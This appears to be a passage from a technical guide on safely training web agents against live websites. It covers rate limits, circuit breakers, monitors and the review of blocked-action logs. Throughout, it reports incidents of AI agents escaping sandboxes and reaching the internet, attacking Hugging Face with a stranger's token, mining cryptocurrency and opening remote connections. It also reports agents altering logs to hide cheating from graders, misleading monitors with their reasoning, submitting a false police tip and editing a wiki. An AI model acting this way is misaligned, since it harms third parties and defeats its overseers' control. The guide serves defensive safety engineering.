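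Little's law also explains why website owners limit simultaneous requests. If a database search takes 30 seconds, starting one every second keeps 30 running at once.

### Choosing the limit

Websites differ greatly in how much traffic they can handle. According to the IETF slides, Wikimedia's sites receive about 25 billion page views a month, or nearly 10,000 a second, so another 80 a second would add less than 1 per cent.

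The website of PmWiki, a program for running wikis, has far less capacity. In *Too many requests*, gnuzoo (2025) complained that the site often refused requests, and was told that AI scrapers had at times made the server unresponsive. Under high load, the site allows each IP address at most 10 requests in 20 seconds. Three agents sharing an address would exceed that limit if each loaded a page every 5 seconds.

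Some site owners publish their limits. Wikimedia asks anyone using one of its main APIs without logging in to send one request at a time and fewer than 5 a second. Users who log in may send 3 at a time and 10 a second. After any request that takes more than a second to serve, they should wait 5 seconds.

The developer has to check which requests such a limit covers. A bug report for Dillo, a small web browser, quotes a Wikimedia limit of 200 requests a minute for browsers without a login, and suggests that loading images probably exceeds it. If each page takes 30 requests, a single agent that opens a page every 5 seconds makes 360 requests a minute, which would exceed the limit if it covers all of them.

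### Signals from the website

If a site's owner publishes no limit, the developer has to watch how the server responds. A server can refuse excess requests with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may include a Retry-After header with the time to wait. http.dev's *429 Too Many Requests* explains that the standard does not define how a server counts requests or identifies users, so the developer can't work out the limit in advance.

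Even if a site isn't refusing requests, it may not be able to handle the load. One user reported on Wikimedia's bug tracker that 45,852 requests succeeded in 8 minutes, about 96 a second, before the server began returning HTTP 429 (Too Many Requests) errors.

When a 429 arrives, the proxy could respond as follows:

1. Hold requests from every session to that website, since the limit may apply to all of the developer's traffic.
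2. Wait for the time given in Retry-After. If the header is missing, wait 1 second, and double the wait after each further refusal.
3. Add a random delay to each session's wait.
4. Resume at a lower rate, and charge every retry a token.

If 400 sessions all wait exactly 60 seconds, they return together and may overload the site again. Adding a random delay of up to 60 seconds spreads them out to about 7 a second, and the token bucket reduces that to the permitted rate. Each retry should also use a token, because retries multiply traffic when a site is already overloaded. Yang and colleagues' system can retry a browser step twice, which could triple the number of requests. If refusals continue, a circuit breaker should stop the traffic.

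Many websites respond to automated visitors with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block them, instead of a 429. Bai and colleagues told their agent not to solve CAPTCHAs and to go to another relevant website instead. This respects the first site owner's wishes but moves the traffic to someone else's server. For their official benchmark scores, Yang and colleagues used a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and reduces blocking. Using such a service in training would suppress one of the few signals a site owner can send.

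Spreading traffic over many IP addresses has a similar effect, because a site that counts requests by address treats 100 machines as 100 visitors. Crossref expects its new limits to affect mainly users who send large volumes of complex requests from multiple addresses.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should rate-limit agents that identify themselves instead of blocking them. The argument concerns agents that act for a person, so it gives site owners little reason to admit agents in training. A developer can still identify its training agents by labelling their traffic and including a contact address, so that a site owner can complain before the server fails.

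### Caching

A cache avoids some requests: the proxy stores a file the first time a session loads it and gives the copy to later sessions. If 25 of the 30 requests on each shop page fetch images, style sheets and scripts that rarely change, a full cache would reduce the 2,400 requests a second to 400. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to cache it. It should fetch prices and stock levels from the site every time, and never share pages from logged-in accounts between sessions.

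Caching works only when sessions request the same thing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents requested one news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and that text from their queries for crime data appeared in a public log. This suggests that the agents added different text to the address each time, so a cache would have treated each request as new. A budget that counted all requests to the same page, whatever text was added, would have been more reliable.

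### Evidence of strain on websites

Most measurements of automated load concern crawlers, not agents in training. According to Wikimedia figures published in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, bots account for 65 per cent of the foundation's most expensive traffic but only 35 per cent of page views. Per page view, bots therefore generated about 3.4 times as much of this traffic as people did.

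According to the IETF slides, the difference arises because people mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia's caching centres can often serve, while crawlers also visit obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. Web agents may place a similar load on those data centres if their tasks send them to pages that few people read.

*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that bots tend to arrive in bursts and were disrupting many online cultural collections. Most owners did not recognise the bot traffic until it affected their websites, so a developer can't treat an owner's silence as a sign that the traffic is harmless. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) reports a 300 per cent surge in automated traffic. Both findings concern bots in general.

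Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (October 2026) reports that, according to Wikimedia, OpenAI's agents sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's servers. These included hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching a database of facts. Wikimedia said the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

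It is uncertain whether the agents' queries caused the outage. Spread evenly over a month, 300,000 queries would have reached the service about once every 9 seconds, which would hardly overload it. Bursts or unusually demanding queries could have done so, and a limit on the average rate would not have prevented either.

It is also unclear whether these agents were in training. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes the agents in the related wiki incident as "models being trained", but says they were working on a benchmark, which developers often use for evaluation.

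Heavy automated traffic can also affect a site's other users. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) attributes the foundation's new limits to a rise in automated requests since 2024. On Wikimedia's developer mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026), one participant feared that volunteers would give up on small jobs if they had to ask permission first. According to a reply, existing exemptions and generous limits for logged-in users should cover most cases.

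### The cost to training

Limits slow training. Browsers occupy memory while they wait, and the expensive processors that run the model sit idle if too few screenshots arrive. Better scheduling can recover some of this time. Using 64 processors for the browsers, Bai and colleagues collected 1,800 rollouts in 264 minutes when sessions had to wait for one another, and in 48.6 minutes when each could proceed at its own pace. With rate limits, a scheduler could similarly start new tasks on websites that have tokens left.

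Slow rollouts can also go stale. The training software may update the model several times during an 88-minute rollout, so the recorded behaviour comes from an older version. Yang and colleagues observed a related problem when they reused rollouts. Two passes over each batch worked best, but with three passes the success rate on test tasks peaked early and later declined. They did not test delayed rollouts, but delay and reuse both mean training the model on an earlier version's behaviour.

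Rate limits and session caps can also bias training towards fast websites. Yang and colleagues' system collects rollouts until it has 48 usable groups, then updates the model. If some sites are much slower than others, most of those groups will come from the fast ones, so the agent will learn mainly from websites with powerful servers and generous limits. The developer can reserve some of the groups for slow sites, but then has to wait for them or accept staler rollouts.

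Bai and colleagues stopped visiting websites that blocked their agent, which can also narrow the training set. In a separate experiment, they removed half of the subject areas from training, and the best success rate on unfamiliar websites fell from 34.5 to 31.0 per cent. Losing slow or restrictive sites may lower the success rate less than losing whole subjects.

Limits may offset some of the slowdown they cause by preventing blocks. Bai and colleagues found that websites blocked their agent more often as training went on, which is consistent with site owners reacting to the volume of traffic. Yang and colleagues attributed 51 of 100 failed attempts to problems with access or the environment. If lighter traffic prevented some of these failures, more rollouts would produce useful scores. No published experiment appears to have compared training with and without per-site limits.

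### Harm at a low rate

A low request rate protects a server's capacity, but a single request can still harm someone. The false tip to the Philadelphia police took one form submission, which every rate limit and concurrency cap described here would have allowed.

The takeover of the German developers' wiki was also slow. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months, a somewhat lower count than SiliconANGLE's. Fortune's count works out to about one edit every six minutes. A limit of 1 request a second would have allowed over 300 times as many.

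Slowing a run down doesn't reduce the expected number of accidents if the run still completes the same number of rollouts. At 13,600 rollouts an hour, an accident that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would happen about every seven hours instead of every hour. The longer gap helps only if somebody is monitoring the run and can use the extra time to notice the first accident and prevent the next.

State-changing actions therefore need a separate budget from page loads. If a reviewer wrongly judges a form harmless, a budget of 20 submissions for the whole run would limit the damage.

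## Circuit breakers: automatic stops for a website, a run or a whole training job

A circuit breaker automatically stops traffic to a website, or stops a run, when a measured signal crosses a threshold. A rate limit only slows traffic, even if the site has begun to fail. The programmer Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker pattern in his book *Release It!*, and *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) explained it with short code examples. AI researchers also use the name for an unrelated method that alters a model's internals to prevent harmful output.

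Three Dots' *Circuit Breaker* distinguishes rate limits, which engineers set before problems occur, from circuit breakers, which react to failures whatever their cause. A developer needs both, because a rate limit that is normally safe for an online shop may be too high during a sale, when customers use up much of the server's capacity.

### Closed, open and half-open

The names of a breaker's three states come from electrical wiring, so "closed" means that traffic flows.

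- **Closed:** the proxy forwards requests to the website and keeps a record of recent failures.
- **Open:** the failures have crossed the threshold. The proxy refuses every request to the site without contacting it, and a timer starts.
- **Half-open:** the timer has run out, and the proxy lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If they fail, it opens again and the timer restarts.

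According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the timer gives the failing system time to recover. Fowler is mainly concerned that the program making the requests can run out of resources while it waits for answers. He mentions more briefly that an open breaker takes load off a struggling server, which is the greater benefit when training on live websites.

As with rate limits, all sessions need to share one breaker per website. If each of 100 machines had its own breaker that opened after four failures, the site could fail 400 times before the last machine stopped.

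No AI developer appears to have published a breaker of this kind for training on live websites. Bai and colleagues came close when they stopped visiting sites that blocked their agent.

### What counts as an error

Fowler advises that some errors should not trip the breaker, and that different errors can have different thresholds, such as 10 for timeouts and 3 for failed connections. For a web agent, the rules might be:

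| Response | Effect on the breaker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No answer before the timeout | Counts as an error | The server may be overloaded |
| Status 429, or a server error (500 to 599) | Counts as an error | The site is refusing traffic or failing |
| CAPTCHA page | Counts as an error | The site is trying to keep automated visitors out |
| Notice that the site has banned the visitor | Opens the breaker at once | The owner has made a decision, and more requests would ignore it |
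| Status 404, "Not Found" | Does not count | The agent probably followed a bad link |
| Refusal by the developer's own allowlist | Does not count | The website never received the request |

A CAPTCHA page can arrive with the same status code as an ordinary page, so the software has to recognise it by its content. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't read the content or the status code, so the harness has to report them from the browser.

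### Choosing the window and the threshold

Fowler's simplest breaker opens after five failures in a row. It reacts quickly when a site goes down completely, but any success resets the count, so if 40 per cent of requests failed at random, the breaker would take about 160 requests on average to open.

An error-rate breaker instead calculates the share of failures among the most recent requests, known as a sliding window. Suppose 5 per cent of page loads on the shop's website normally fail, and the breaker opens when the share reaches 20 per cent. If failures are independent, the chance that a window of *n* page loads trips the breaker although nothing is wrong is:

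P(false trip) = the sum, over every *k* from 0.2*n* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* page loads fail. For a window of 20, the breaker trips after four failures, and the chance of that is about 1.6 per cent. For a window of 100, it trips after 20 failures, and the chance is about one in ten million.

The longer window reacts later because it contains more old successes. When the error rate jumps, the number of page loads before the breaker opens is roughly:

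delay ≈ *n* × (trip point − normal rate) ÷ (new rate − normal rate)

The table applies both formulas to a website that receives one page load a second. False trips are more frequent than the chance for a single window suggests, because the breaker checks again after every page load.

| Window | Chance that one window trips falsely | Average time between false trips | Delay if every page load fails | Delay if 40% fail |
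|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6% | 8 minutes | 3 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 50 | 0.016% | 14 hours | 8 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.00001% | 2.5 years | 16 seconds | 43 seconds |

With 50 websites, a window of 20 would cause a false trip on one of them about every 10 seconds, while a window of 100 would cause one every two or three weeks. The longer window is clearly better here, since it delays a stop by at most about half a minute. But on a site limited to one page load every 10 seconds, the 43 seconds become seven minutes. Failures on real websites also tend to come in clusters, so false trips would be more common than in the table.

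A window can also cover a period of time, such as the last minute. It then needs a minimum number of page loads, because otherwise a single failure in two loads would be an error rate of 50 per cent and would open the breaker.

Many websites in a large task set would never reach the minimum. Outside its 20 most frequent sites, WebGym has barely more than one task per website. For such sites, counting consecutive failures is more practical, though it can miss partial failures.

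### How web agents react to failing websites

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested how agents respond to failing websites, which a developer might hope they would notice and leave alone. They placed a proxy between the agents and the websites that replaced some responses with faults. It simulated a network error with a 10-second delay followed by an error page, and a server error with status code 500. In a further test, they told the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error.

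The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and worked on 1,415 tasks from three existing test sets. The table shows the share of tasks they completed.

| Test set | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (replica sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (replica sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
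| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

The last row is uncertain because the paper's table implies that refreshing gives a gain of 11 percentage points for server errors on WebVoyager, while its text gives 0.25 per cent. Whichever figure is right, current models would probably recover more often.

The number of steps matters more to a website's owner. On WebArena, agents that met a network error usually gave up, and the average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. On REAL, the instruction to refresh raised the average from 6.3 steps to 19.0 without improving success. An agent trained to persist could therefore send more traffic to a site when the site is least able to handle it. WebVoyager's software sends the agent to Google after an error or a CAPTCHA, which moves the traffic elsewhere. Because an agent's response to errors depends so much on the model, the prompt and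 the harness, it is safer to build the stopping rule into the proxy.

Kara and colleagues suggest that a sharp fall in steps and cost can alert developers to an infrastructure failure. But on WebVoyager, network errors raised the average number of steps from 17.1 to 24.4, so a breaker that monitors these measures should react to large changes in either direction.

The same technique can test the breaker. Before training, the developer can point the sessions at its own server, have the proxy replace every second response with a server error, and confirm that the breaker opens for all 2,000 sessions. Kara and colleagues did not try this, but their proxy can already inject a fault at every second or every tenth visit to a page.

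### Outages, retries and restarts

The breaker should open even when a website is down for everyone and the training traffic didn't cause it, because extra requests could slow the site's recovery and the developer loses only some rollouts. To find out what happened, an engineer can open the site once from an ordinary office connection. If the page loads, the site has probably blocked the training traffic, and the engineer should contact the owner before sending any more.

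If the breakers for all 50 sites open within a minute, the fault is almost certainly in the developer's own proxy or network. The whole job should then pause, because otherwise the scheduler would keep starting rollouts that cannot succeed.

Retries suit brief glitches and a breaker suits lasting outages, as arc42's *circuit breaker* explains. Using both carries a risk, because work piles up in a queue while the breaker is open, as Three Dots warns. At one page load a second, a 10-minute stop leaves 600 page loads waiting, so the rate limit has to stay in force when the breaker closes. It is simpler to end the affected rollouts, label them as interrupted and start again later.

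The developer should discard queued form submissions. If an order timed out, the shop may still have received it, so a retry could place it twice. Trial requests should only open ordinary pages.

Requiring more successful trials also involves a trade-off, because it makes the breaker less likely to close on a failing site but more likely to stay open on a healthy one. The online guide *circuit breaker* gives a common setting, in which three successes close the breaker and one failure reopens it. If half of all requests were still failing, three trials would all succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and ten trials only 0.1 per cent. But on a healthy site with a 5 per cent error rate, ten trials would all succeed only 60 per cent of the time, so the breaker would often stay open unnecessarily.

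More trials don't help if the agents' own traffic caused the failure. The server recovers once the traffic stops, so the trials succeed, but it fails again when the sessions return. With a 10-minute timer, this could happen about 140 times a day. Doubling the wait after each failure would reduce that to eight times on the first day. The developer should also resume at a lower rate and require a person's approval after, say, the third trip.

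### Harm that produces no errors

An error-rate breaker would have recorded the false tip to the Philadelphia police as a success, because the website accepted the form. The edits to the German developers' wiki also went through. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it.

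If no task on a website requires the agent to post anything, a breaker can limit this kind of harm by opening after a few state-changing actions. The agents edited the wiki about once every six minutes, so a threshold of 20 edits would have stopped them after about two hours instead of two months. A complaint from a website's owner should also open that site's breaker immediately, before anyone investigates whether the complaint is justified.

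Even a threshold of 20 is too high for the police form, where the first submission was harmful. When a single action can cause harm, the breaker has to check each action before it happens and stop the individual run (one rollout or one attempt at an evaluation task) if it would be harmful.

### Stopping one run

The classifier that Anthropic deployed after the summer's incidents is a breaker of this kind. When it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reacts when a model unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic has since deployed a version adapted for training in its higher-risk RL environments.

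Ending the task gives more protection than only blocking the action, since a blocked model may try another way. A breaker that ended the task would have had plenty of time to act during the break-ins, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In September, Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have stopped the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour "reliably". The classifiers that protect the released model Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Anthropic already knew the cases, as it did in the tests it reported in October. It does not appear to have published how often the live monitors stop harmless runs.

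Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to set up a similar stop. A model-based or rule-based monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the exercise. The monitor needs a description of what the exercise permits, because a network scan may be part of the task on one machine and an attack on another.

A false alarm that stops only one rollout does little harm. If a classifier wrongly stopped one rollout in 10,000, the hypothetical job with 109,000 rollouts an hour would lose about 11 an hour. If every alarm stopped the whole job instead, training would hardly progress.

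### Stopping the whole job

Stopping the whole job needs stronger evidence than stopping one run. The developer could pause the job after 25 alarms in an hour. With an average of 11 false alarms an hour, this would happen by chance only about once in eight months. But a single genuine escape should be enough to pause the job. All 2,000 sessions use the same model, so if one copy has found a way out, others may soon find it too. In the 10 minutes a person might take to assess an alarm, the job would complete another 18,000 rollouts.

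Some signals are clear enough to stop the job automatically. For example, no rollout has a legitimate reason to reach the test server that the developer left off the allowlist, so a visit to it means the network boundary is open and every session should close. For less certain alarms, the job could pause if nobody responds within a few minutes.

People made the stops that AI developers have reported at this scope. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and halted all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. That was about six months after the first break-in. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models.

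Anthropic ended its pause of higher-risk RL environments in stages. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments had to wait for an updated classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping altogether, despite their pauses.

Stopping an RL job doesn't undo what the model has already learned. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before this behaviour appeared, and changed the environments. Developers therefore need to save copies often enough that going back doesn't discard too much training.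 Restoring a copy doesn't reverse the model's effects on other people's websites.

### Who may restart it

Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand. For training on other people's websites, permission to trip the breaker should be separate from permission to reset it. Any engineer should be able to stop traffic, because an unnecessary stop only delays training. Restarting traffic requires more care because it can cause further harm.

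A website's breaker can reset itself after ordinary server errors, but a person should reset it after a ban. *Circuit Breaker Stability Pattern* describes a version that stays open until an administrator closes it. The failure count then restarts at its limit, so the breaker trips again quickly if the fault remains. A run that a classifier has ended should not resume. The breaker must run outside the session so that the agent cannot access it.

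After a whole training job is stopped, someone who isn't responsible for the training schedule should approve the restart, using conditions written in advance. Anthropic set such a condition in October when it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the company will restore access only once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

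In July, agents regained internet access a day after OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations, which illustrates the risk of restarting too soon. A half-open stage for the whole job might have limited the damage. The job would run a few dozen closely watched rollouts first, then several hundred, and return to the full number only after both groups had finished without an alarm. A small group can still miss a flaw that only a thousand cooperating agents would find, so the automatic stops have to remain active after the restart.

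## Reviewing the record of blocked actions

A circuit breaker can stop a run without anyone knowing why the safeguards refused so many actions. The developer can look for the reason in the blocked-action log, which records every refusal. The log can show gaps in the allowlist, tasks that no agent can complete, and agents that are trying to get around a limit.

### What an entry should contain

No AI developer appears to have published a log format for training web agents, so the example below follows ordinary security practice. An agent looking for the blue cotton shirt clicks "Buy now", and the proxy refuses the connection to `pay.shop.example`. A useful entry would contain:

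- **Time:** 14:03:27 UTC on 12 January 2027
- **Run:** the numbers of the training job, task, rollout and step
- **Versions:** the saved copy of the model, the allowlist and the proxy software
- **Requested action:** a click on "Buy now", which led to a connection to `pay.shop.example`
- **Rule applied:** refuse any host without an allowlist entry
- **What the agent did next:** returned to the search results and finished the task

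The proxy and the harness each supply part of the entry, so both have to record the same rollout number. At 400 page actions a second, timestamps alone would not reliably show which click caused which request. The software fills in the last field later, for example after the agent has taken five more steps.

If each entry includes the model version, the developer can compare the number of blocked actions per 1,000 rollouts during training. A steady rise would suggest that the agent is learning to test its limits. OpenAI noticed such a rise only when it reviewed past training after the Hugging Face attack.

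The log should contain placeholders instead of passwords, and the developer should store it where the agent cannot change it. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### Harm that no rule blocked

A log of blocked actions doesn't record harmful actions that the safeguards allowed. It would not have included the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the edits to the German developers' wiki. It would also have been empty during the break-ins in Irregular's evaluations, because the open connection blocked nothing.

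An empty log can mean that the agents behaved well, that the boundary is open, or that the logging has failed. The pre-flight check helps distinguish these cases, because its request to the developer's own test server should produce a refusal and a log entry.

The developer also needs a record of permitted traffic. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it discovered its incident through permitted traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security monitoring on 28 July 2026 flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They had ended all the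 runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The response was fast, but the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had relied on general security monitoring and says monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

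For a web agent, the amount of data it sends could be a similar signal. A search for a shirt sends a few kilobytes, so an upload of several megabytes deserves attention. But the false police tip was a short text, so no volume threshold would have flagged it. To find such cases, the developer also has to log permitted form submissions and have someone read at least a few from each form.

### Firewall alerts that exposed a training problem

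*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how network alerts revealed unwanted behaviour during RL training of ROME, a model for coding and other multi-step tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started these actions itself.

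*Let It Flow* describes an agent that opened a remote-access connection from a training machine to an outside address and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them. The paper reports that the first signal came from security monitoring, "not from training curves", so a team that watched only the agent's scores might have noticed nothing.

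The timing and the logged tool calls make it fairly clear that the agent caused the traffic. But the account doesn't include the number of episodes involved, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. If each alert had carried a shared rollout number, the researchers could probably have traced the traffic to the agent on the first morning.

### Sorting refusals by cause

Most blocked actions in a web-agent run will have an innocent explanation. The table lists five common causes, with signs that a reviewer or program can look for.

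| Cause | Typical signs | Response | Change to the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing legitimate domain | Many attempts at one task fail at the same host, and the task's known solution needs it | Correct the list and discard the affected rollouts | Propose an entry for that host, which a second person reviews |
| A page's own background requests | The request follows every page load, without a click by the agent | Keep logging the refusals, but send no alerts | Add the host only if the page fails without it |
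| Broken task | Every attempt fails, and agents start trying many different hosts | Withdraw the task until someone has repaired it | None, unless the repair needs a new host |
| Ordinary exploration | One or two refusals, after which the agent returns to the task | Count the refusals and let the rollout continue | None |
| Deliberate attempt to get round a limit | The agent tries variations of a refused action or looks for another route | End the rollout, alert a person, and check whether any attempt succeeded | Never add the destination; remove any permitted host that offers a way round |

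The host name alone is rarely enough to explain why a blocked request was made. Suppose the proxy refuses a connection to a file-sharing site. The museum may keep its exhibition catalogue there, or one of its pages may load an image from the site. The agent may also have followed a stray link, or it may be looking for somewhere to upload data.

The agent's response to a block is more informative. Anthropic tested how its models would have reacted during the summer's break-ins if Claude Code's classifier had blocked their actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get round a block with a similar action, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, though it continued to gather information.

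The internal research model rarely continued its attack after a refusal. But the classifier would have refused only 7 per cent of that model's actions, compared with 66 per cent of Mythos 5's and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, so it might not have prevented the harm. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests. In normal use, Claude Code asks the user what to do after three refusals in a row. In training, the harness could end the rollout at that point and alert a person.

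Broken tasks need a quick response because they can lead to deliberate attempts to get around restrictions. According to OpenAI, on 12 May 2026 an agent in training could not find a protein database file that its task required, and left a message asking other agents for it. The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. After public searches failed, it used a stranger's exposed access token to look for the file on Hugging Face. If someone had withdrawn the task after the first failure, the second agent would have had no reason to use the token.

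Anthropic found similar behaviour in training on simulated websites and applications. Some tasks could no longer be solved as intended, and Mythos 5 responded by inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other users' accounts. In about 0.025 per cent of its RL episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that the environment was a simulation. At that rate, the hypothetical run, with 109,000 rollouts an hour on other people's websites, would produce about 27 such cases an hour.

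Before adding a blocked host to the allowlist, the reviewer should ask whether the task's known solution needs it, and then apply the same checks as for any other entry. A large number of refusals is not a reason to add a host, because adding the most requested hosts every week would in effect let the agents write their own allowlist.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the run produces 50,000 refusals a day, or about one for every 700 page actions. Fifty of them are serious, meaning the agent was deliberately trying to get round a limit. A classifier checks every refusal, catches 95 per cent of the serious cases, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

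- **Real alerts:** 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
- **False alerts:** 0.02 × 49,950 = 999
- **Share of alerts that are real:** 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 999) = 4.5 per cent

The classifier is accurate, but harmless refusals outnumber serious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. This is called the base-rate problem. Reviewing the roughly 1,050 alerts at three minutes each would take about 52 hours, a day's work for seven people.

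The table shows how far different changes would help.

| Change | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Serious cases missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,047 | 4.5% | 2.5 |
| Catch every serious case | 1,049 | 4.8% | 0 |
| Cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% | 147 | 32% | 2.5 |
| Remove 45,000 refusals with a known harmless cause first | 147 | 32% | 2.5 |
| Have a second, equally good classifier check every alert | 65 | 69% | 5 |

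Removing blocked actions with a known cause is probably the easiest improvement, because a few background hosts and broken tasks may account for most of the log. This could also remove a serious case, so the software should keep an entry for review if the log shows that the agent itself opened a host that normally only page scripts contact.

The figures for the second classifier assume that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If both misclassify the same entries, the second removes few false alerts. The second classifier can also discard real alerts, which is why the number of missed cases doubles.

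The harness could also end every rollout that the classifier flagged, which would affect at most 0.04 per cent of the run's 2.6 million daily rollouts. The developer could then reserve human review for repeated attempts, new routes and any sign of success.

### Real alerts that reviewers and monitors dismissed

Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms. A high rate of false alerts may help to explain this. When more than 95 per cent of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic says that a person had to assess each flagged environment, but doesn't give the share of alerts that were false.

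A developer can measure how often reviewers make this mistake by mixing known serious cases into the queue. If reviewers dismiss 4 out of 20, they are probably dismissing about a fifth of the real serious cases, although a test this small gives only a rough estimate. It also helps to require a written reason for each dismissal and to have a second person check a sample.

Automated monitors can fail in a different way, because the model's own reasoning can mislead them. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

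Removing the reasoning isn't always better. The same monitor caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions alone did not trigger the monitor. A developer could therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alert, though this would also produce more false alerts.

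The agent's explanation could mislead human reviewers in the same way. The review software could show them the refused action and the rule that blocked it, and reveal the explanation only after they have recorded an initial judgement.

### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic's reviews in 2026 show that a developer can find incidents by searching old records. The first review, in July, covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the second day, Anthropic had identified three incidents involving six runs.

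That is about one run in 23,500. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would have flagged about 2,800 harmless runs along with the six.

The review was incomplete because Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. Anthropic later explained that this search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. A safer method is to start from the scheduler's complete list of runs and confirm that the scan covered each one.

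Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. In the second, Claude reviewed those transcripts, which would have taken people more than 150,000 hours at one minute each.

The search found the four known incidents again, so the method can detect break-ins like them. But Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that the first scan had set aside. A random sample of these could reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, or 472,000 transcripts.

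When agents train on live websites, the first scan for public web addresses would hardly narrow the search, because nearly every rollout contains them. The developer would need to look for more specific signs, such as hosts unrelated to the task, submitted forms, and refusals followed by another attempt.

Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip, and did so only after publishing the results of the larger search. That search may not have covered the transcript, or the one invented form entry may have seemed too minor to flag compared with a break-in. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those two months on a false lead.

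### Early signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The table lists the alerts and observations in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance was still not apparent to the leaders of incident response in early July |
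| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders found an unauthorised account, took the service offline and made repairs; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the evaluation |

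On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the responders knew the most important facts: which evaluation was responsible, and that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. More alerts might not have helped, because the staff had no rule that made such a finding a reason to stop.

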